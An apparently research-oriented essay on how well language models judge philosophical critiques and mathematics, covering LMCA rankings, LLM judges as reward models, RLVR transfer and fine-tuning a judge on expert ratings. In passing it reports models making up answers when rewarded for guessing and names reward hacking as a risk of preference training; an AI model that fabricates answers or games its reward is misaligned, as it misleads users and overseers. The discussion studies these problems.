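Cooper and colleagues had some reason to worry that more capable models would not be better at rating arguments. Developers may have trained newer models more heavily to please users, which could make them less critical, and safety training could make models reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. Their 2025 ranking of models largely removed this worry. They gave each model a simple prompt without examples and measured its ranking error on 856 pairs of critiques, using Emery Cooper's ratings as the standard.

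| Judge (2025 ranking) | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| o1 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

In most cases, newer models did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than the later models o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the differences are within or close to the margin of error of about 0.02 on each score.

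All these models are now out of date, but the pattern has roughly continued. By August 2026, scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, in which LMCA has a weight of 60%, had risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. General ability still doesn't perfectly predict a model's score on the index. Cooper and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash beat their companies' other models on many outside benchmarks but not on this index.

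Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of arguments about 20 debate topics and said which was better in its logic, its power to persuade, or its contribution to resolving the disagreement. The researchers turned these choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ such that

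P(argument *i* beats argument *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument of strength 3 would thus beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Llama-70B agreed most with the human choices, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, and its rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. Smaller models were less accurate but more often repeated their answers when asked again.

These results provide less evidence about expertise than LMCA does, because the human choices came from crowd workers. Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed. A kappa of 0.493 could be close to the best possible score, and a model that judged logic better than the workers did could score lower.

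A correlation across models also doesn't show whether solving a particular problem helps a model judge answers to it. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) addresses this by separating the problems each model had solved from those it had not. For every combination of model and dataset, the model was much more likely to find the first wrong step in a solution if it had solved the problem. This could be because judging depends on solving, or because some problems are harder than others. A long or obscure problem may be difficult to solve and difficult to check for separate reasons.

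The relation between solving and judging seems to vary with problem difficulty. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), accuracy at checking rises almost linearly with accuracy at solving on problems of medium difficulty, but not on easy or hard ones. On the hardest problems, models that solve somewhat more still cannot handle the material, so they are little better as judges. On easy ones, judges differ mostly for reasons other than solving ability.

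The link between solving a problem and judging an answer to it also varies with the type of task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how well models solve a task and how well they check answers to it. But checking was especially accurate, relative to solving, on Sudoku, on two sets of mathematics problems, and on 3SAT, in which a model must find values that make a logical formula true. For other tasks, the researchers conclude that checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. Rating an argument in ethics probably lies between these extremes. Checking whether the argument is valid is like checking a Sudoku grid, but noticing that its author has ignored a well-known reply requires knowing that reply.

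### Where the two abilities come apart

Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee a correct verdict on somebody else's answer. *S2J* (2025) calls the failure rate the solve-to-judge gap:

gap = P(the model judges wrongly | it can solve the problem)

If a model can solve 80 of 100 problems and misjudges answers to 20 of those 80, the gap is 25%. The researchers found a significant gap in existing judges, though they also concluded that a model's ability to solve problems limits its ability to judge answers. In *Variation in Verification*, one model solved a problem correctly but missed an error in another model's reasoning about it. Such a judge has the knowledge it needs but does not apply it, so practice at judging might help it more than learning more facts.

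*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers evidence that checking can also succeed where solving fails. Three models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own steps, and people marked which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had written correctly. The researchers suggest that a judge may therefore not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

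The comparison is less favourable to checking than it looks, because a judge can score as high as the share of correct steps without checking any of them. If 80 of 100 steps are correct, a judge that approves every step is right about 80. To reach 85, it has to reject five more bad steps than good ones. The result shows that models can recognise some of their own mistakes after making them, but not that a much weaker model could recognise the same mistakes.

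Models may also be bad at checking their own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that when one model checked another's answers, verification brought larger gains on tasks that models solved well, but when models checked their own answers, the gain had essentially no relation to how well they solved the task. A plausible explanation is that a model checking its own wrong answer will often repeat the mistake that led to it.

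### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A weak judge can still be useful if the model it trains learns more than the judge knows. In 2023, Collin Burns and others at OpenAI tested this in what they called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model labelled examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels, to find its ceiling, and calculated

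share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 85%, the student has recovered 10 of the 25 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, or 40% of the gap. Students consistently did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a model at the level of GPT-2, with an addition to the method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions. It recovered much less of the gap when it learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task most like judging reasoning. Hao Lang and others reported in 2025 that debate between models improves this kind of training.

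The student can outperform its supervisor because it already has most of the ability it needs, and the labels only have to indicate which task to do. It can also ignore the supervisor's mistakes when they follow no pattern. Judging is harder when the judge is used as a reward model, because the policy keeps producing new answers and training makes any that the judge wrongly approves more likely. We therefore need experiments that train a policy with judges of different ability.

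### Which judges improved a policy

Aggarwal and colleagues ran such experiments with a method they call RLLM, or reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. They trained their main policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple program cannot reliably check, such as finding all polynomials *p* for which *p*(*x*² + 1) = *p*(*x*)² + 1. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem. The judge, which had no reference answer, reasoned about each solution and gave it 1 if it judged the solution correct and 0 if not.

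Some of the judges were ordinary models given a prompt. The researchers trained others to judge before using them to rate the policy. They collected 16 answers to each problem from the policy and had GPT-OSS-120B label each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. They then trained the judge on 18,774 of these answers, half of them correct, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. The training of these judges therefore depended on reference answers, although they were not given any when they rated the policy.

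The table gives the policy's average accuracy on competition mathematics before and after training. The averages for OctoThinker-8B cover six benchmarks, the others five.

| Policy | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B (weaker at mathematics) | 35.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge | 35.2% | 37.8% |
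| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | 35.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 35.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-120B | 35.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 57.7% | 62.3% |
| OctoThinker-8B | Qwen3-1.7B (smaller but better at mathematics) | 10.3% | 15.1% |

The judge that was weaker than its policy, Llama-3.1-8B, barely helped. It solves about 3% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition, while the policy solves 45%. After training with this judge, the policy did better on three competitions and worse on two. This is one weak judge, from an older family of models that was not built for long reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much weaker than its policy a judge can be and still be useful.

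A judge's ability matters more than its size, as the results for OctoThinker-8B show. Its accuracy rose on every benchmark after training with a much smaller judge. On the five competitions used in the other averages, that judge solved 35% of the problems, while OctoThinker-8B solved about 2% before training. A bigger judge does not always help, since GPT-OSS-120B was no better than Qwen3-32B as a judge for Qwen3-1.7B.

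Qwen3-1.7B also improved on all five competitions when it trained on its own verdicts. As the judge, it could reason before giving a verdict, but as the policy, it wrote its solutions during training without extended reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B solves 35% of the competition problems with extended reasoning and only 10% without it, so it was probably better at mathematics as the judge than as the policy.

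Training Qwen3-32B to judge made its verdicts about 10 percentage points more accurate, but the same training barely improved Qwen3-1.7B's. The results of Aggarwal and colleagues support the claim that a more capable judge usually helps more, but not their stronger conclusion that the judge must be sufficiently more capable than the model being trained on its verdicts. Qwen3-8B gained nearly as much from its own verdicts as from those of Qwen3-32B after it was trained to judge. On a test of physics, which the training problems did not cover, Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better after training on its own verdicts (17.8%) than on those Qwen3-32B gave before it was trained to judge (16.5%).

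Some of the differences also come mostly from one competition, HMMT 2024. The policy scored 1.5 points higher with the trained Qwen3-32B judge than with the untrained one, but on the other four competitions it averaged 45.9% with the trained judge and 45.7% with the untrained one. HMMT 2024 also accounts for almost three quarters of what Qwen3-8B gained from its own verdicts.

Which model wrote the practice answers also seemed to matter. When Qwen3-32B learned to judge answers by Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, it became more accurate on that model's answers. But with these judges, Qwen3-1.7B reached only 41.1% and 40.4% respectively, slightly less than with the untrained judge. A judge can therefore get better on a fixed test without becoming more useful to a policy that writes different answers. Similarly, Aggarwal and colleagues found that a reward model that gives a score without writing any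 reasoning raised the policy's accuracy only to 36.0%, although it was the best public model on a leading benchmark for reward models.

### Reference answers and rubrics

The judges were much more accurate when given a reference answer. On a held-out set of answers, the reference raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and adding judge training brought it to 92%.

Giving the judge a reference answer did not always help the policy. When Qwen3-1.7B judged itself, references raised its accuracy after training from 38.8% to 40.7%. With the untrained Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy was 41.2% with references and 41.9% without, and with the trained judge it was 43.2% and 43.4%. So references supplied some useful knowledge that the weak judge lacked, while the stronger judges already had enough knowledge to train this policy. On problems with simple numerical answers, the trained judge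 without references did a little better (41.2%) than a program that compared each answer with the known one (39.6%).

Comparing an answer with a reference also takes some ability. The expressions −4*n*i and −4i*n* are the same, but Math-Verify, a widely used checking program, rejected one when the other was the reference. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with complicated answers and references, using three different checkers. Its average score on a range of benchmarks was 13.3% before training. The score rose to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker and to 16.3% with Math-Verify, but fell to 9.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for such comparisons. On 168 disputed comparisons, the small model's verdicts had matched people's 83% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B's had matched 95% of the time.

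They take this as evidence that even a slightly imperfect checker can seriously harm training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both views could be right about different kinds of error, since random mistakes do less harm than a consistent bias towards one type of wrong answer.

For questions without a single right answer, experts can instead write a rubric of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes the usual method, in which a judge assesses a response on each criterion and a formula combines the results into one reward. The paper warns that the reward then depends strongly on the judge's quality.

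A general rubric, like LMCA's, can help by explaining what the ratings mean. Clear instructions alone can make a large difference, as they did in Beesetty's study of mathematical word problems. But a general rubric adds no knowledge of the subject. Claude Opus 4 had LMCA's definitions and still gave a high rating to the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

A rubric for one question can supply that knowledge. For this argument, an expert could write that a good critique must recognise that someone can accept the first premise and deny that anyone has moral obligations. A judge that would never have produced this point could still check whether a critique conflicts with it. Zheng and colleagues did something similar in mathematics, giving Gemini-3-Pro a human-written list of the assertions each solution needed. On a conceptual question, though, an expert can list only the considerations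 she has thought of, so a judge that follows her list strictly may give a low rating to a good objection she missed.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that a judge that reasons already applies such criteria without anyone writing them down. This is plausible for criteria the judge knows, but it doesn't help with the point that Opus 4 missed.

### Rated examples and comparisons

Cooper and colleagues use rated examples when they test how well models write critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position that already has three rated critiques. A second model receives LMCA's rubric and the three critiques with their ratings, then rates the new one. Cooper and colleagues describe the second model's ratings as fairly accurate but give no figure, so the size of the benefit from the rated examples is unknown.

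The examples show the judge how strict the experts are, and they can also contain the knowledge it needs. Suppose the experts gave 0 to a critique that located the moral claim in Aunt Dahlia's first premise, and 1 to a critique that located it in the second. A judge given these examples can rate a new critique that makes either point by matching it to one of them, even if it does not fully understand why the point succeeds or fails. If the new critique raises an entirely different objection, the judge has to rely much more on its own ability.

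This help takes less expert time than having experts rate everything the policy writes, but it still takes a lot. At ten minutes per rating, rating three critiques for each of 1,000 positions would take 500 hours. After that, the judge could rate any number of new critiques of those positions.

Ocampo and colleagues also showed the models three example pairs for each topic: one in which the first argument was clearly better, one in which the second was, and one tie. The examples made the larger models' choices more stable when the researchers repeated the test. The more stable choices were not necessarily better, since a judge can apply the wrong standard consistently.

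Even without expert material, a judge can compare the policy's answers with one another. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ordinary chatbot requests, with Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge. They measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to a fixed opponent's. On difficult requests, the win rate was 6.4% before training, 5.3% after training with a judge that scored one answer at a time, 8.5% with a judge that compared pairs, and 10.1% with one that compared three answers at once. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly one point. Comparison seems to make judging easier, perhaps because a weakness stands out more next to an answer that lacks it. But GPT-4.1's preferences don't measure truth, and if all the policy's answers share a mistake, comparing them will not reveal it.

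### When nobody can help the judge

A judge may have no reference answer, rubric or rated examples for a new conceptual question. It can still compare arguments and check whether the steps in each one follow, but it has to rely on what it already knows to decide which considerations matter most.

For a weak policy this may be enough, because developers can choose a much stronger model as the judge. They have no stronger judge for their most capable model, but they can give it more time to judge an answer than it had to write one, as when Qwen3-1.7B judged itself, or have their experts focus on the questions where its verdicts are least reliable.

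A model can probably judge its own answers more easily in mathematics than in philosophy. A model that reasons longer about a mathematics problem solves it more often, so it has a better answer to compare with its first attempt. On LMCA, GPT-4o's ranking error was only about 16% lower than that of random ratings, so its own verdicts would have been a very noisy reward to train it on. GPT-5's error was 54% lower, so its verdicts would provide a better training signal. But even a better judge can make the same mistake as the policy it judges. Opus 4 misread the Aunt Dahlia argument, and if it had been judging a policy that misread it in the same way, training would have reinforced the mistake.

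## Does training on checkable problems improve judgement where nothing can be checked?

Training on checkable problems probably improves judgement elsewhere somewhat, but nobody has separated its effect from the other changes between models. If the effect is large, developers can train on mathematics and code and get better philosophy as a by-product, and ratings of reasoning may be unnecessary. Newer models rate conceptual arguments better than older ones. But in 2025, long reasoning, which developers train mainly on mathematics and code, hardly improved the ratings that models gave.

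### What might carry over

Researchers call training on checkable problems reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They hope it teaches habits useful in any subject, such as looking for a counterexample before accepting a claim. Claude Opus 4 overrated the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument because it did not look for a counterexample.

The habit would help less with the critique about IVF and deafness, where a rater has to decide how much weight to give the known objections to person-affecting views. A mathematics problem usually includes everything that matters and has one answer, so a model trained on such problems gets little practice at weighing considerations.

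Even in science, rewarding a model for what people can check may train it to prefer the worse theory. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* gives the example of Copernicus, whose 1543 model of planets circling the sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's older model with the Earth at the centre. A reward for accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's model. Most astronomers had accepted that the Earth goes round the sun long before anyone measured stellar parallax, the apparent shift of a star as the Earth moves, in 1838. According to the essay, they relied on judgement and heuristics that nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward.

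The essay also describes how Urbain Le Verrier explained Uranus's unexpected path by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. Similar reasoning about Mercury's orbit led them to look for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. A reward based on the outcome would have reinforced this way of reasoning in the first case and discouraged it in the second. These examples are good evidence that outcomes can be a slow and noisy guide to judgement. They don't show whether skills learned on easier problems, with quick and reliable answers, would carry over to problems like these.

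### Extended thinking in 2025

Many models can write a long chain of thought before their visible answer, which developers call extended thinking or just thinking. Cooper and colleagues compared LMCA ratings with and without thinking for ten pairs of models. The table gives the ranking error, so lower is better.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
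| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

The error was lower with thinking in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one. On average it fell by only 0.001. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.02, which is larger than any of the differences. (The margin on a difference could be smaller, because both versions rated the same critiques.)

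This somewhat surprised Cooper and colleagues, who believe longer reasoning can produce better ratings. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

The results also have other possible explanations. One is that the models reasoned even with thinking turned off. For example, Opus 4's visible answer about the bad Aunt Dahlia critique discusses each of the seven measures before rating it. Turning thinking on therefore adds longer reasoning before this short reasoning, and the short reasoning may already provide most of the benefit.

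Each Claude and Gemini pair is also a single trained model, tested with thinking switched on and off. Switching thinking off doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If training on mathematics had made Opus 4.1 better at spotting bad arguments in general, both of its scores would have improved, and the difference between them could still be close to zero.

The Qwen and Mistral pairs are a better test of the training, because their developers released separate versions with and without thinking. The four thinking versions had an average error 0.003 lower than the versions without thinking, but this difference is again too small to mean much.

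The paper's full ranking contains some evidence for transfer. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't use extended thinking, in the same week of April 2025. Their ranking errors were 0.094 and 0.127, a larger gap than the margins of error can easily explain. The smaller models o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.104 and 0.128. On the custom loss, which uses all seven ratings, both reasoning models did clearly better than their counterparts (0.236 against 0.338, and 0.276 against 0.356). But the models in each pair may differ in much more than their reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model without extended thinking, had a ranking error of 0.103, about the same as o4-mini's.

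### A larger benefit in 2026?

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a newer comparison, in which reasoning lowered the ranking error of both models.

| Model | Immediate rating | Rating after reasoning | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 | 23% |

The researchers obtained immediate ratings and ratings after reasoning in different ways. For an immediate rating, Qwen had to answer with a digit from 0 to 9, and they averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability Qwen gave it. If it put half its probability on 6 and half on 8, the rating was 7. Opus 4.8 doesn't provide these probabilities, so they asked it for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. The ratings after reasoning are averages of only three answers. Averaging more answers removes more noise, so this difference probably favoured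 Opus's immediate ratings and made reasoning look less useful than it is. The change of rating scale could have favoured either kind of rating.

The researchers describe the test as small and give no margins of error. The improvement of 0.015 for Opus 4.8 is no bigger than the largest difference in the 2025 table. The 2026 test also compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas the 2025 models reasoned briefly even with thinking turned off. So the larger benefit for Opus 4.8 is not good evidence that training in mathematics has begun to carry over to judgements that can't be checked since 2025.

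Opus 4.8 did better with immediate ratings (an error of 0.0651) than Opus 4.1 did with extended thinking (0.086). The comparison is rough, because the two tests may have used different critiques, but it suggests that much of the improvement between these models lies in what they recognise about an argument before any long reasoning. RLVR could have caused this, but so could better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) or more human feedback. For Qwen, a short fine-tuning on expert ratings lowered the error much more than reasoning did.

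### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The longest record of progress is the Conceptual Reasoning Index by Cooper and colleagues, which runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100. LMCA has a weight of 60%, and 20% each goes to ACCoRD, the set of consistency tests, and to DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). Because noise in the human ratings limits the LMCA score to about 85, the estimated ceiling for the whole index is

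0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

DTBench is about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent has done. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. The closed box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is taking only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, you can expect 990,000 dollars if you do that and 11,000 if you take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and the open box adds a thousand dollars either way.

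A question about what each decision theory recommends has a correct answer, even though philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. The index counts DTBench's 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, but not the 130 that ask about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the scored questions right, compared with the 40% that Epoch AI says random guessing would get.

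The index has risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and shows no sign of flattening. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6 (±2.1), about 17 points below the ceiling. The best models have almost solved DTBench, so nearly all further progress has to come from LMCA and ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027, but are very uncertain about ACCoRD.

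If training on checkable problems mainly improved checkable skills, we would expect models to master DTBench first, because it is the part of the index with an answer key. But that order is weak evidence, because choosing the right option from a short list may be easier than rating an essay's critics as an expert would.

### Why the trend does not reveal its cause

Each point on the trend is a company's most generally capable model at the time. A new model can differ from its predecessor in size, training text, amount of RLVR and training on human preferences. The rise would look much the same if RLVR had caused all of it, or if RLVR had slightly harmed the models' judgement and better pretraining had more than made up for this. Cooper and colleagues also ran every model at its maximum effort, so the index doesn't separate better immediate judgement from better use of a long chain of thought.

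The pseudonymous writer williawa (2026) doubts that general progress has much to do with conceptual reasoning, and in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* calls weakness at it "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities". Williawa thinks this weakness is a large part of what makes current AI systems safe, and therefore opposes efforts to remove it.

More capable models usually rate critiques better in the LMCA rankings, with exceptions such as Fable 5, which seems to count against the claim. But companies tend to improve many abilities at once, so two abilities can improve together even if neither depends on the other. The rankings therefore show some correlation across models, but they don't show whether more training in mathematics would by itself make a model better at philosophy.

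### Could the training do harm?

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* considers a more pessimistic view, that RLVR makes models worse at philosophy. It proposes that a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) from before heavy RLVR may do better conceptual work than the finished model. It cites the computer scientist Wei Dai, who argues that AI abilities are skewed even more than human ones towards short, easily verified tasks, and that models are even worse at philosophy than people are. He worries that AI systems that are persuasive but bad at philosophy could derail philosophical progress.

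RLVR could do harm by teaching models to guess. "I don't know" typically earns a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, so guessing earns more on average. According to the essay, o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1.

Developers can correct this fault by changing the reward. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses half a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 1/3. Damani and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, supports this, because a penalty for misplaced confidence made their model better calibrated even on unfamiliar questions. Both the version with the penalty and the version without it were trained on checkable questions, so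 the overconfidence came from the form of the reward.

It is less clear that a better reward would help with questions that have no settled answer. The right response to "Which moral theory is correct?" may be that nobody knows, and the right response to "Why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?" is that he did not. The essay's author knows of nobody who has measured whether models accept such questions more readily as RLVR continues, but thinks it could be done.

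RLVR may also narrow the range of ideas that a model produces. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts before training. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%. But with 50 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both (its chance of solving each is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995), while the trained model would solve only the first. Researchers have reported this pattern for some open models in mathematics and code. Other groups dispute it and report that longer, better-controlled training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

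The evidence of narrowing is weaker still for philosophy. Most measures of diversity compare words and phrases, so they can't easily distinguish a model with fewer ideas from one that expresses the same ideas in fewer ways. Some of the lost answers were bad, so losing them does no harm. Diversity also falls at other stages of training, including training on human preferences, so RLVR may not be the main cause. The training may also suppress ideas without deleting them, since asking for several different answers recovers some of the variety.

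The checkpoint essay also grants that RLVR provides much of what makes a model useful for research, such as keeping a long argument coherent and checking its steps. It suggests that one model could generate ideas, which takes range, and another could attack them, which takes rigour. This affects how we read the index, because LMCA's contribution to it measures only how well a model judges critiques. A model's index score could rise steadily while its own critiques became increasingly alike.

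### Reinforcement learning on fuzzy tasks

People often reply to the pessimists that reinforcement learning also works on tasks without a checkable answer. DeepSeek used it on both kinds of task to train R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. Late in training, fixed rules supplied the rewards for mathematics, code and logic, while reward models that captured human preferences scored answers to general requests. Their scores for helpfulness depended only on the final summary, not on the reasoning that led to it. Some users thought R1 wrote better fiction than earlier models.

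If they were right, the improvement still isn't evidence that skills carry over from mathematics, because R1 was also trained on human preferences. The same problem affects any comparison of finished models. A reasoning model that judges arguments well may have learned to do so from checkable problems or from rewards for answers that people liked. Ratings would be unnecessary only in the first case, and the second raises the problem of reward hacking.

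### What controlled comparisons can tell

Among the experiments described earlier, Pisano and Navigli's comes fairly close to a controlled test, which would change only the model's training. Adding planning problems to the training data of a judge of mathematical steps improved its verdicts in science, medicine and logic, although the judge also received more data overall. Sun and colleagues' results are less encouraging. A judge that specialised in mathematics beat a newer general model of similar size in that subject but lost to it in science and logic.

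All the questions in these tests had checkable answers. To test whether training on such questions also improves judgement on conceptual ones, a developer could train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on an equal amount of other material, then have both rate the critiques in LMCA. Immediate ratings would show whether the mathematics training had changed the model's judgement, and ratings after reasoning would show whether it had learned to reason more usefully about arguments. Experts could also rate critiques written by each copy and count the distinct objections in them.

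Companies probably have much of the material for such a test already, because they save checkpoints to resume interrupted training. The checkpoint essay recommends that they keep copies from before and after each major kind of training. Comparing these copies may still not isolate the effect of one kind of training, because companies mix the stages, and a model that has had no reinforcement learning may have learned from reasoning written by models that have.

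## What does fine-tuning on human judgements teach a model?

Fine-tuning on a few hundred expert ratings can make a model much better at predicting how the same expert would rate other arguments. The most direct evidence comes from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, in which researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on ratings from LMCA and changed nothing else. In one test, twelve passes through 262 rated critiques halved the model's ranking error. It is less clear what the model learned. It may have started to use philosophical knowledge it already had, adopted one rater's standards, or learned to give lower ratings to writing that resembles a language model's.

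### Ratings without written reasoning

Models usually reason before they rate a critique in LMCA. Supervised fine-tuning in this format would require good examples of such reasoning. LMCA has very few because the experts mostly gave numbers, which take much less time than written reasoning. Reasoned ratings also vary between attempts, so researchers have to run several attempts and average the ratings.

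The researchers therefore trained Qwen to give the immediate one-digit ratings described earlier. Before a model writes its next token, it gives every possible token a score *z*. The researchers kept only the scores of the ten digits and turned them into probabilities:

*p*(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*₉))

The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities, so the same critique always gets the same rating. Before training, the ratings Qwen gave immediately were only slightly worse than the ones it gave after reasoning.

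The researchers left Qwen's own parameters unchanged and trained a small addition to them, called a LoRA adapter. Where the original model multiplies by a large matrix *W*, the adapted model multiplies by *W* + *BA*. *B* has only 16 columns and *A* has only 16 rows. If *W* had 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it would contain 25 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together would contain 160,000.

### A target shaped like a bell curve

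The simplest way to train such a judge would be to penalise the difference between its average digit and the expert's rating, but very different judges can have the same average. Suppose the expert's rating corresponds to 4.5 on the scale of digits. A judge that puts half its probability on 4 and half on 5 has an average of 4.5, and so does one that puts half on 0 and half on 9, as if the critique were either worthless or perfect. The penalty is zero for both, so training would not favour the first, more sensible judge.

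The judge that divides its probability between 0 and 9 is also unstable. If a slightly different critique moves a tenth of the total probability from the lower digit to the higher one, this judge's rating rises from 4.5 to 5.4, while the other judge's rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

The researchers avoided this by training the whole distribution towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. A bell curve over ten digits is usually written as

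*q*(*k*) = exp(−(*k* − *y*)² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−(*j* − *y*)² / 2σ²)

where *y* is the expert's rating on the scale of digits, σ sets the width of the curve, and the sum runs over the digits from 0 to 9. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's probabilities:

loss = −Σₖ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*)

For example, with σ = 1 and an expert rating of 4.5, the target puts 35% on each of 4 and 5, 13% on each of 3 and 6, and nearly all the rest on 2 and 7. A judge with exactly these probabilities has a loss of about 1.4. A judge that puts 49% on 0 and 49% on 9, and spreads the remaining 2% evenly, has a loss of about 6.0.

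The bell curve also allows for noise in the expert's ratings. If training treated the expert's digit as the only right answer, then for a critique she rated 6, a judge that put 90% on 7 and spread the rest evenly would get the same loss as one that put 90% on 1 and spread the rest evenly. With the bell curve, the first judge's loss is 3.4 and the second's is 4.5. This suits LMCA, whose experts could not always explain why their ratings differed.

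### How much the judge improved

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a judge on each split for three epochs (passes through the training set). Training reduced the ranking error on the test critiques in all five splits. The trained judges closed about half the gap between untrained Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models reasoned before rating, and each of their ratings was an average of three attempts, while the trained judges answered immediately.

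Three epochs were too few. When the researchers trained for twelve epochs in a follow-up on the fourth split, the ranking error fell much further.

| Language of the test critiques | Before training | 3 epochs, 343 critiques | 12 epochs, 262 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

In English, the error fell by 31% after three epochs and by 52% after twelve. The longer run used fewer critiques because the researchers had set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation. But it repeated them more often, so the judge was trained on about 3,100 ratings, counting repeats, compared with about 1,000 in the shorter run. At ten minutes each, an expert could produce 262 ratings in about 44 hours.

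After twelve epochs, the judge reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, with a fit of 0.98, up from 0.20 after three. LMCA's experts often change a rating when they look again, so a judge that fits the ratings this closely has probably memorised some of the noise in them. Its error on the test critiques still fell, although memorising noise often makes a model worse on new cases.

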